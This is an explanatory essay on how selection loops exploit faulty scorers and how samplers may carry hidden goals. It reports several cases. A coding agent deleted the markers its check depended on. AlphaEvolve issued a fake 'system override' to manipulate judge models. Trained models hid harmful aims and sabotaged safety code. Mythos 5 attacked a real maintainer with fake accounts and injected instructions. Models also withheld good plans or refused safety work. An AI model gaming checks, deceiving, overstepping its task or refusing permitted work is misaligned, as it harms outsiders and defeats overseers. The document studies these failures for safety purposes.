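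| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scorer alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Scorer minus unfamiliarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Subtracting unfamiliarity from the score raised the peak in every case and removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, though, the loop did best when it ignored the scorer and chose the most familiar answer, because the scorer's ratings had become misleading and combining them with familiarity made the choices worse.

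Favouring familiar answers also has drawbacks. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that scored highest out of 1,000 was long, incorrect and in the wrong format, and the correction moved it to 996th. Some of the benefit may therefore come from penalizing bad formatting. A hospital using such a correction might also reject a single shared queue for all surgeons if its sampler rarely suggested anything similar.

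### Robots choosing their next move

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements for a robot arm. The arm was simulated, and its 60 tasks included putting an apple on a plate without touching an obstacle or a person's hand. In each round, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted five steps of each and scored them for progress and safety. The robot carried out the sequence with the best score, and the loop began again a few moments later.

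The researchers then put three errors into the scorer and changed nothing else. One added noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. With a single draft, and so no selection, the robot finished 43.8 per cent of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3 per cent. The table gives the results with 75 drafts.

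| Scorer | Safe completion, best-of-n | Safe completion, soft | Rule broken, best-of-n | Rule broken, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added error | 49.8% | – | 4.5% | – |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

On average, a faulty scorer removed much of the benefit of selection but did not make the robot perform worse than it did with no selection. The soft-selection results use favourable settings from the four that the researchers tried, so they probably somewhat overstate the method's performance. With the two arm errors, soft selection completed more tasks safely than best-of-n did with the error-free scorer. That scorer covers only the next five steps, so even without errors its score is a proxy for finishing the task.

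In some groups of tasks, performance did peak and then fall as the number of drafts increased. On the hardest tasks near a person, with the arm modelled as too strong, safe completion fell from 82 per cent at 30 drafts to 70 per cent at 75, and rule-breaking rose from 10 to 18 per cent. When the task was to place a banana and the arm was modelled as too weak, 40 per cent of attempts broke a rule at 5 drafts and 80 per cent did at 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, and the banana figures rest on ten attempts each, so they show that the problem can occur but give little evidence of how often.

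The most useful finding for safety concerns a filter. Using saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, the researchers discarded every movement the scorer predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 drafts to 161 with 75. A longer search found more movements that were dangerous, looked safe and scored well, and the filter could not catch them because it relied on the same faulty predictions. (With 5 drafts the filter left nothing to choose from in 268 decisions, which the count excludes, so part of the rise may come from counting more decisions.)

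The researchers also adjusted how much weight the score gave to safety and to progress, choosing the weights that gave the best results under the error-free simulator. This helped a little when the arm was modelled as too strong, but made both measures worse when the arm was modelled as too weak. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero. Safe completion went up slightly, and so did rule-breaking.

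### Does training exploit a scorer more than selection does?

Of these experiments, only the one from 2022 compared best-of-n with actual reinforcement learning on the same learned scorers. The result depends on what is held equal between the two methods.

At equal KL divergence, selection exploited the scorer more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning needed more nats both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because it counts every change in a model's outputs, including those unrelated to the score. Training might alter a model's style, for instance, which would use up nats without affecting either score, while best-of-n selection uses nats far more efficiently.

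Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold score but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n did. Neither comparison supports the idea that selection inherently exploits a faulty scorer less than reinforcement learning does.

The strengths that developers can afford are a different matter. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold score are

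best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where each method has its own α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting point at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Suppose the peak comes at 4 nats, which takes about 150 drafts. The loop would lose its whole gain only at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million drafts. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting point at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as the ideal one would throw away everything it had gained. Developers can easily train for too long by that much, but they won't draw 24 million drafts by mistake.

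These figures extend the fitted curves beyond the data and assume a scorer good enough to peak at 4 nats. With the weak scorer on BigBench-Hard, selecting from 512 drafts, which is only 5.2 nats, lowered accuracy to 1.7 per cent. In practice, a scorer's errors will usually do less damage in selection than in training because selection stops sooner, but a bad enough scorer fails within a few hundred drafts.

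Heavy-tailed errors could reverse the comparison at equal KL divergence. In the earlier example, one draft in a million has an error above 1,000. A trained model that produced such drafts 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by at least 10 while staying only 0.08 nats from the base distribution. Best-of-2 is 0.19 nats away and can at most double the one-in-a-million chance. Kwa and colleagues prove that models like this exist whenever the scores are heavy-tailed, however small the KL divergence. They don't show that training would find one, and they think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing.

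In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that repeatedly replacing the scorer during training with one trained on fresh comparisons should raise the peak gold score.

Later work hasn't settled the comparison. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted their 8,192 drafts to imitate ideal KL-penalized training, and the peak gain followed the same square-root-of-logarithm pattern as best-of-n. But they were still selecting from a fixed set of drafts without changing the model's weights, and they leave training for future work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a model directly on preferences. Quality again rose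 and then fell, along a curve of the same form as for reinforcement learning, but these methods have no separate scorer that a selection loop could also use.

A fair test would use a current model and one scorer, tune selection and training separately, and compare the worst outputs as well as the average ones. The 2022 reinforcement learning runs mostly used default settings, and Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. They thought more capable models might do so, and that their curves might then no longer hold.

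## Does being able to read the scorer tell people what it will select?

The hospital's managers can read in their scorer that it counts a patient's wait from the day a clerk registers the request. They can't learn from that line alone that the winning plan will restrict registration to an hour of phone calls each weekday morning. They would have to think of that plan themselves, or run the loop and see what it selects. Somebody then has to recognize that the plan is bad before staff close the online form.

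People who call an external criterion inspectable may mean that anyone can read the scorer's text, that someone knows which candidates would score highest, or that someone would notice a bad winner in time. People can find a scorer easy to read and still have no idea what will win. For example, one geometry problem is to find the flat shape of largest area that can slide round a right-angled bend in a corridor of width 1. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried the problem on AlphaEvolve, give the largest area as about 2.22. Mathematicians had known a shape of that size for decades, but Jineon Baek proved only in 2024 that no larger shape can get round the bend.

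People who write the scorer may not know what it will select either. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

Reading reveals most about a proof checker, and progressively less about a test program, a simulator, a learned scorer and a human rater.

### Proof checkers

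A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The score is pass or fail, so a longer search can't find a proof that passes by a wider margin. A reader who understands the statement being proved knows what every accepted proof establishes, even if nobody can follow the proof. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats a pass as strong grounds for belief, but only in fields that have a reliable checker.

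That condition can fail even in mathematics. AlphaEvolve found new Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite versions of three- and four-dimensional space. For three dimensions, one AI system proved a set's size and another, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand.

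With a proof checker, the risk moves to the statement being proved. Suppose the hospital wants a booking program and asks for a proof that the program never gives two patients the same appointment. A program that never books anyone would pass.

A more useful statement can leave gaps too. A company might prove, for example, that single-threaded programs built from one of its software libraries can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That statement doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once, inputs above the limit, or programs that return a wrong answer without crashing. A careful reader can list these gaps before anyone writes a proof, but still has to judge whether they matter to the library's users.

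### Test programs

A test program runs each candidate on chosen cases and compares the results with the right answers. Its code is as exact as a proof checker's, but it doesn't determine what a candidate will do on any other case. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that tile an n × n grid, and scored them only on grids where n was a perfect square. One of the resulting programs was optimal for every perfect square but inconsistent for other sizes.

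Sometimes the tests reveal little even about the cases they cover. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks for models that write kernels, small programs that carry out a calculation on a graphics chip, and it checks the kernels on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identifies tasks where such inputs reveal almost nothing. In one, the kernel must return x − 2, or 0 if that is negative. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0 will pass, and will be very fast. In another, the kernel must compute the average of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their average is 1/n whatever the input. These flaws are easy to understand once someone points them out, but both tasks look like ordinary parts of a neural network.

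Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran an evolutionary loop on KernelBench. In February 2025 it announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. The scorer checked that a kernel's output matched PyTorch's and measured how long the kernel took. Outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm the speeds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. One of the outsiders, a Twitter user, had helped identify the exploit.

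Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how this type of exploit can work. The test runs PyTorch's version first, which can leave the correct output in the chip's memory. If the test then reads the candidate's output from the same place, a kernel that does nothing will pass.

Sakana tightened its evaluation code. Its researchers later built a stricter test program, which varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced that program and also reported results from a newer loop on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. The loop's kernels averaged 3.13 times PyTorch's speed, but only 1.49 times once the researchers excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels that cheated appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast.

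*Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats these failures as a gap in the specification. Sakana had implicitly claimed that a kernel worked for every input shape in a given class, but the tests included no held-out shapes to check this.

Stricter tests haven't ended the problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports kernels that moved their work to an untimed queue on the chip, so they seemed to finish almost instantly. Others saved results from earlier runs or tampered with the test environment. The benchmark's designers added a defence against each kind of exploit they saw.

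Another approach is to examine the winners, as *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the paper reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct. If that kernel had gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the paper rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

### An agent that removed the evidence

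*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a loop that evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus the Python code around it. The loop has agents rewrite their own code, scores the new versions and keeps an archive of them. It doesn't change the model's weights.

In one experiment, researchers wanted to stop a model from making up tool use. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call, such as a test run in which everything passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model, averaged over three tasks.

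Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to find even though the model could still invent tool calls. The researchers noticed, and could show which lines the agent had changed because the archive records every edit. They don't describe fixing the check, but point to agent 96, which scored 1.67 by reducing invented tool calls. A loop that returned its highest-scoring agent would have returned 114.

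They had already hidden the checking functions from the agents as a precaution. This kind of gaming happened more often when agents could see those functions. A scorer that people can read is therefore safer if the sampler can't read it. Hiding the scorer from the sampler may be hard when a model has helped to write it, as in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), where AlphaEvolve rewrote a verifier to run up to 10,000 times as fast.

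### Simulators and other approximations

A simulator's code shows what it assumes about the world, but a reader also has to know where those assumptions are wrong. In the robot experiments, the faulty simulators contained a plausible but incorrect figure for how strongly the arm responds to commands. Mathematical scorers have a similar problem when they replace an exact condition with something a computer can calculate quickly.

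Georgiev and colleagues made such a mistake with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A theorem gives the lowest possible density of triangles for any density of edges, so they already knew the best possible curve and wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. Its programs generated 100 graphs at a time. The scorer plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined neighbouring points on the plot with straight lines, and gave better scores for smaller areas under those lines.

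The true curve consists mostly of arches, so a straight line between two points on an arch passes beneath it, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve's programs placed their points so that these lines cut off as much of the arches as possible. The mathematicians noticed because the resulting area was smaller than the proven minimum.

They fixed this by drawing a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. A general inequality guarantees that the true curve never rises above any of these lines, so the region under all of them always contains the region under the curve. After this change, no set of graphs could score better than the correct answer, and AlphaEvolve converged to it.

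Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, describes another loophole in his blog post *math discovery at scale*. They had asked AlphaEvolve for a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. Because computers round numbers, the scorer accepted distances that were very nearly equal, so AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, where the differences were too small for the scorer to detect. The scorer the mathematicians published divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the corners makes the score worse. With that scorer, AlphaEvolve could give every corner three equidistant corners, but never four.

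Tao recommends exact arithmetic where possible and worst-case assumptions elsewhere. For the corridor problem, the scorer counted only the parts of a shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Otherwise, a shape could have passed through the wall while moving from one checked position to the next.

The hospital could similarly have its scorer add the longest plausible delay before registration whenever a plan changes how patients register. The telephone plan would then probably lose. But somebody would first have to realize that this delay matters, which the managers missed.

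### Learned scorers and human judges

A learned scorer consists mostly of numbers, and people can learn almost nothing about which plans it overrates by reading them. A language model used as a judge has instructions in plain English, but these describe how it should judge, which may differ from how it will.

Georgiev and colleagues tested this with a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before three doors that hide prizes of 0, 100 and 110 dollars. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about a particular door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and AlphaEvolve wrote programs that asked the questions and chose a door. Each program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements.

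Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won 110 dollars every time. It averaged only 83, because the models playing the guards got confused by questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the average to 94. AlphaEvolve then switched to manipulation. In its final question, it announced a critical system override and ordered the guard to answer truthfully, which won 110 dollars every time. The mathematicians could read both the scoring rule and the guards' instructions, but they could not tell from either that a fake override would work so well.

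In a related game, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that had access to it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but some phrasings got it to state the formula. The mathematicians stopped this by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers, but the model still often answered incorrectly.

Developers can limit the damage by giving such judges a minor role. Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels, but based the final decision on a slower test on a real chip. On small sets split evenly between good and bad kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, the screens were right about compilation 82 per cent of the time, memory access 80 per cent and numerical correctness 73 per cent.

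Human raters are the hardest scorers to predict. Managers can publish guidelines for them, but can't list everything that might persuade a tired rater. A learned scorer with fixed weights doesn't change from day to day, so developers can run thousands of trial plans through it and look for the ones it overrates.

### What the 2.4 per cent counts

The largest recent test of a loop with several layers of protection comes from AI safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that invent ways of training small language models to behave better. The agents, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and social bias. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could read the other agents' results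 before trying again.

For each test of behaviour, the scorer calculated

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and took the geometric mean over three to five tests. If a method closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on another, the ordinary average would be 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. An agent therefore couldn't do well by neglecting one test.

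The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to a further test. A monitor also read each method's code before the scorer would accept it. On the further test, the top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model, so the scores reflected at least some real improvement.

After the runs, another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reread every suspicious record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 methods (2.4 per cent), which Chen and colleagues excluded. This figure counts confirmed attempts whether or not they worked, so it isn't the rate at which cheating got past the scorer. It also leaves out any attempts the monitor missed.

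Most of the attempts were crude. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which exploits the optimizer's curse rather than a loophole in the rules. Ten imitated the format of the tests in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None was among the methods that the study reported as its best.

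A weakness in the rules had a larger effect than the cheating. To protect the models' general abilities, the scorer rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell with the winning methods for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule excludes a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Anyone could have calculated how large a drop could pass from the rule and the number of questions before the first run.

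### Is a faulty scorer easier to fix than a hidden goal?

Defenders of outer selection can accept all these failures and reply that people found them and, in most cases, knew what to change. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the triangle scorer by using a different set of lines, and they didn't need to know anything about how the language model works internally. The fix took effect at once because selection hadn't changed the model's weights, so the model had no learned habit of exploiting the old scorer.

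The programs that get selected can be readable too. One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps schedule work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind (2025) lists code that people can interpret and debug among the program's advantages. Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) could detect perfect scores that came only from weak tests.

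Faults in a scorer can also be easy to find when developers use it for training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a model whose score on a coding test rose by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent. Its scores on other tests hadn't risen, so the developers suspected a trick, and they easily found and fixed the main exploit. But changing the test doesn't undo what training has already done to a model's weights, so this case is better evidence that scorers are easy to repair than that trained models are.

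All this evidence shares a weakness, because each failure came with a clear sign that something was wrong. The triangle score was better than a proven limit, other people could time Sakana's kernels, and Poolside's model had suddenly overtaken much larger ones. A hospital that cut its predicted wait from 29 days to 21 would see nothing so suspicious. The published cases are also only the ones somebody caught, so we can't tell from them how many bad winners went unnoticed.

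Exploits may also be getting harder to spot. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that they are becoming more complex and taking more steps, although it also cites a study in which models explained the exploit in their written reasoning in 72 per cent of cases. None of these studies compares how long people take to find a fault in a scorer with how long they take to find a hidden goal in a model's weights.

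The reply is strongest where people can check a winner independently and with little effort before using it. Georgiev and colleagues could discard a bad program and run AlphaEvolve again. The hospital's managers could repair their scorer too, but if they learned of the fault only after adopting the telephone plan, patients would already have spent weeks trying to get through.

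## Can the sampler still have hidden goals of its own?

Repairing the scorer does nothing about a goal in the sampler. The hospital's loop never trains the sampler on recorded waits, so it can't teach the sampler to chase them, or to chase something that merely goes along with them. That closes one route by which hidden goals arise. But the managers didn't build their sampler. They took a language model that a company had already trained to imitate human text and then, most likely, rewarded for pleasing answers and finished tasks. If the model picked up a goal along the way, the loop will leave that goal where it is, because the loop doesn't touch the weights. (A loop can also put new goals into a model if developers later train on its winners, which is a separate problem.)

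### What earlier training can leave behind

An Anthropic study gives some of the clearest evidence that training on outcomes can produce more than the behaviour it rewards. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a pretrained model about *reward hacks*, tricks that earn a high score without doing the task. They described the hacks either in invented documents added to its training data or in its prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks they knew could be exploited. One trick makes a program exit early with the code that signals success, so the tests appear to have passed without running.

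The model learned the tricks, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked about its goals, half of its replies contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims. In one reply, the model reasoned privately that its real goal was to break into Anthropic's servers, while its visible answer was about being helpful. When they had the model work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

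Safety training with chat-like requests made the model behave well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the hacks. Oddly, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable also helped. It still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

This gives the hospital a reason to select plans instead of training on the score. A model trained on the faulty wait prediction might learn something broader and worse than telephone registration, and best-of-n can't have that effect. But the last remedy suggests that training on outcomes doesn't always spread misbehaviour this far, since the model earned the same kind of reward for the same tricks and changing the instructions removed most of the damage. The researchers also supplied the tricks on purpose, so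 the study doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong like this. The managers would need to know how their own sampler was trained, and its developer may not have told them.

### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

The managers could instead try inspecting the sampler. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a goal in a model and had other researchers look for it. The goal was to do whatever learned scorers rate highly, including things that users wouldn't want. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in these scorers, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited biases in the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned the general goal rather than just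 a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the goal when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and read the replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to get past the model's evasive answers, and used a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into pieces that people can label. The model had learned to conceal the goal when writing as the assistant, but it could reveal the goal when writing the user's side of a conversation.

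Most hospitals would be in the fourth team's position. The other three teams also had the advantage of training data that contained documents about the biases the model exploited. Real auditors may lack this advantage, because there might be no such documents about a goal that arose by accident.

This goal would also be hard to notice in a selection loop, because a sampler that writes whatever the scorer overrates would look unusually good.

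### What a current agent proposes

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several models a hacking exercise in which each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

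In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it, and tried to trick other AI coding tools with hidden instructions. The maintainer rejected the code. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to treat the exercise as impossible within the rules, but AISI found that it also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

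Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. A model on a long task works from a running summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25.

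But when they paused the task and asked, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So a manager who asked a sampler about its plans might get sensible answers that are a poor guide to the plans it writes.

The model gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional, and the faulty ones all favoured carrying on. It most often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, but plenty of human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so its designers must control the target, which assumes that attacking the target was the solution.

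Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model was probably trying to complete its task rather than pursue a separate aim. They suggest that its training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets a task go ahead, but they had no details of the training and call their evidence indirect. So the incident isn't a clear case of a hidden goal. It does show what a capable model may propose when a task is hard, and a scorer that checked only whether the model had found the data would have rewarded this behaviour.

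The problem extends beyond one run and one model. The same researchers wrote 100 simulated exercises, each beginning with a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer, and two of them never did. If a sampler wrote harmful plans 60 per cent of the time, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one of two independent drafts was harmful, so limiting the number of drafts would give almost no protection. Ordinary hospital planning is nothing like these exercises, but people build long loops for the problems that several attempts have already failed to solve.

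Models differ enough that choosing the sampler carefully may matter more than choosing n. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports similar differences in Anthropic's own replays. From one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent.

If the sampler only writes text, a selection loop at least puts a scorer between a plan that serves a hidden goal and its execution. But samplers in newer loops such as AgenticEvolve run their own experiments before the scorer rates anything. A sampler with open internet access could do harm during an experiment, and even a perfect scorer would rate the result too late to prevent it.

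### How a sampler can steer a loop it does not control

Suppose the hospital's sampler does have the hidden goal of keeping registrations down. It can't alter the scorer or pick the winning plan, but it determines which plans the scorer rates.

The simplest way to use this power is to make every candidate serve the goal. One plan is to close the online form, another is to ask family doctors to refer fewer people, and a third is to require paperwork that many patients don't have. The loop then picks the plan with the lowest predicted wait, but registrations fall whichever plan it picks.

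A sampler can pursue a hidden goal even without proposing plans that score well for bad reasons. Suppose that many plans would bring the recorded wait down to 29 days, and that one in 100 of them also discourages registration. An unbiased sampler would write one of those about 1 per cent of the time. A sampler with the hidden goal of discouraging registration could write nothing else, and the scorer would rate its plans just as highly. Picking one option in 100 takes 6.6 bits of optimization, all of it directed at something the scorer doesn't measure. Drawing more drafts doesn't remove this bias, because they all come from the same weights and can serve the same goal without communicating.

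(Agents with internet access might communicate anyway. During the July test, AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.)

The sampler can also withhold good plans. Best-of-n makes any plan at most n times as likely as it is in a single draft, and this limit applies to rare good plans as well as harmful ones. In the earlier table, the sampler wrote the shared queue in 9 per cent of drafts, so 100 drafts would almost certainly include it. If a sampler with a hidden goal wrote it only once in 100,000 drafts, best-of-100 would return it at most 0.1 per cent of the time, and if the sampler never wrote it, best-of-n could not return it however many drafts were taken.

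When a model openly refuses a task, the managers know to look elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four leading models, but two of them often refused tasks relevant to AI safety. If a model instead offers only mediocre plans, the managers can't tell that it is withholding a better one.

A second source of plans is a good defence against withholding. If ten of 20 drafts came from an unrelated sampler that writes the shared queue 9 per cent of the time, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. People could also add it to the list themselves. Adding plans protects much less against harmful candidates, because the biased sampler's drafts are still in the pool and the loop will choose one if the scorer overrates it. A scorer that measured true value perfectly would stop those drafts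 from beating a better plan, leaving withholding as the only problem.

The managers earlier read a large sample of drafts in advance to estimate how often the sampler writes harmful plans. This works only if the sampler writes the same things when it is in use. The newer Anthropic models in Järviniemi and colleagues' exercises attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognized much more often that the exercises were tests of their alignment. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than from spotting the test.

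### Asking a goalless predictor for too much

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a pure predictor, a model that only works out what text is likely to appear given its prompt. They think this kind of model is the easiest to get without hidden goals, but it can still be dangerous, depending on what its users ask it to predict.

Someone shown the record of an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have guessed that outstanding human players produced it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if the managers ask for a plan better than any person would write, an accurate predictor may infer that an AI system wrote it and predict what that system would write. If the most likely author is a powerful AI with harmful aims, the predictor will output its best guess at that AI's plan, without having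 any aims of its own.

Bayes' rule shows when this happens:

odds of an AI author = (chance that such an AI exists × chance that it would write this) / chance that people would write this

Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to a hidden, hostile superintelligence that could produce whatever plan the managers ask for. If people would write a plan that good one time in 100, the odds that the AI wrote it are 1 to 10,000. If people would write it one time in 10 million, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the AI. The AI becomes the more likely author once the chance of people writing such a plan is lower than the chance that the AI exists.

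A predictor that imitates a hostile superintelligence can be dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent itself and has never seen writing by one. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does his best to imitate such an AI. Following his advice would be unsafe even though he has only human intelligence.

A small piece of evidence comes from an early GPT-3.5 model, which wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". When asked for an author at the top of the page, before the article, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have taken its own text as a sign of AI authorship, but it had also been trained to follow instructions, which might have made it more likely to mention AI.

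A prompt that presents an astonishing plan as already published can make a hostile AI the predicted author. Best-of-n with an ordinary prompt can't do this, because it multiplies the frequency of any kind of draft by at most n. If one draft in a million imitates such an AI, best-of-100 returns one at most once in 10,000 runs. Hubinger and colleagues similarly estimate that a predictor can be run roughly 1/p times before one run imitates a deceptive AI, where p is the chance in each run. They add that the runs may not be independent. If the runs all rest on the same prediction about whether the future contains deceptive AIs, either all of them imitate one or none do, so the number of runs hardly matters.

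Loops of several rounds lose this protection because each winner goes into the next prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding a predictor's research back to it, because a year of research that appears overnight is even harder to explain as human work than research that took the full year. If each round made the human explanation ten times less likely, it would be as likely as the one-in-a-million AI explanation after six rounds and less likely after seven. The predictor might instead correctly attribute the earlier rounds to a model like itself, but they consider that dangerous too, because it might not predict that such a model would be trustworthy.

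One of the many remedies they consider is to describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, which would make it less likely that anyone builds a powerful AI later. This can't push the chance of a hidden AI below what the predictor already assigns to one existing today. Training the predictor only on older data could lower that starting chance, but it would also give the predictor less to learn from and limit what people could usefully ask it. Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would be safer, but they expect it to cover few useful tasks. Their most dependable advice is to ask for less, staying close to what people might plausibly have written. The hospital can follow this advice easily, because people have proposed evening clinics and shared queues many times, but someone who wants a cure that no researcher has found can't.

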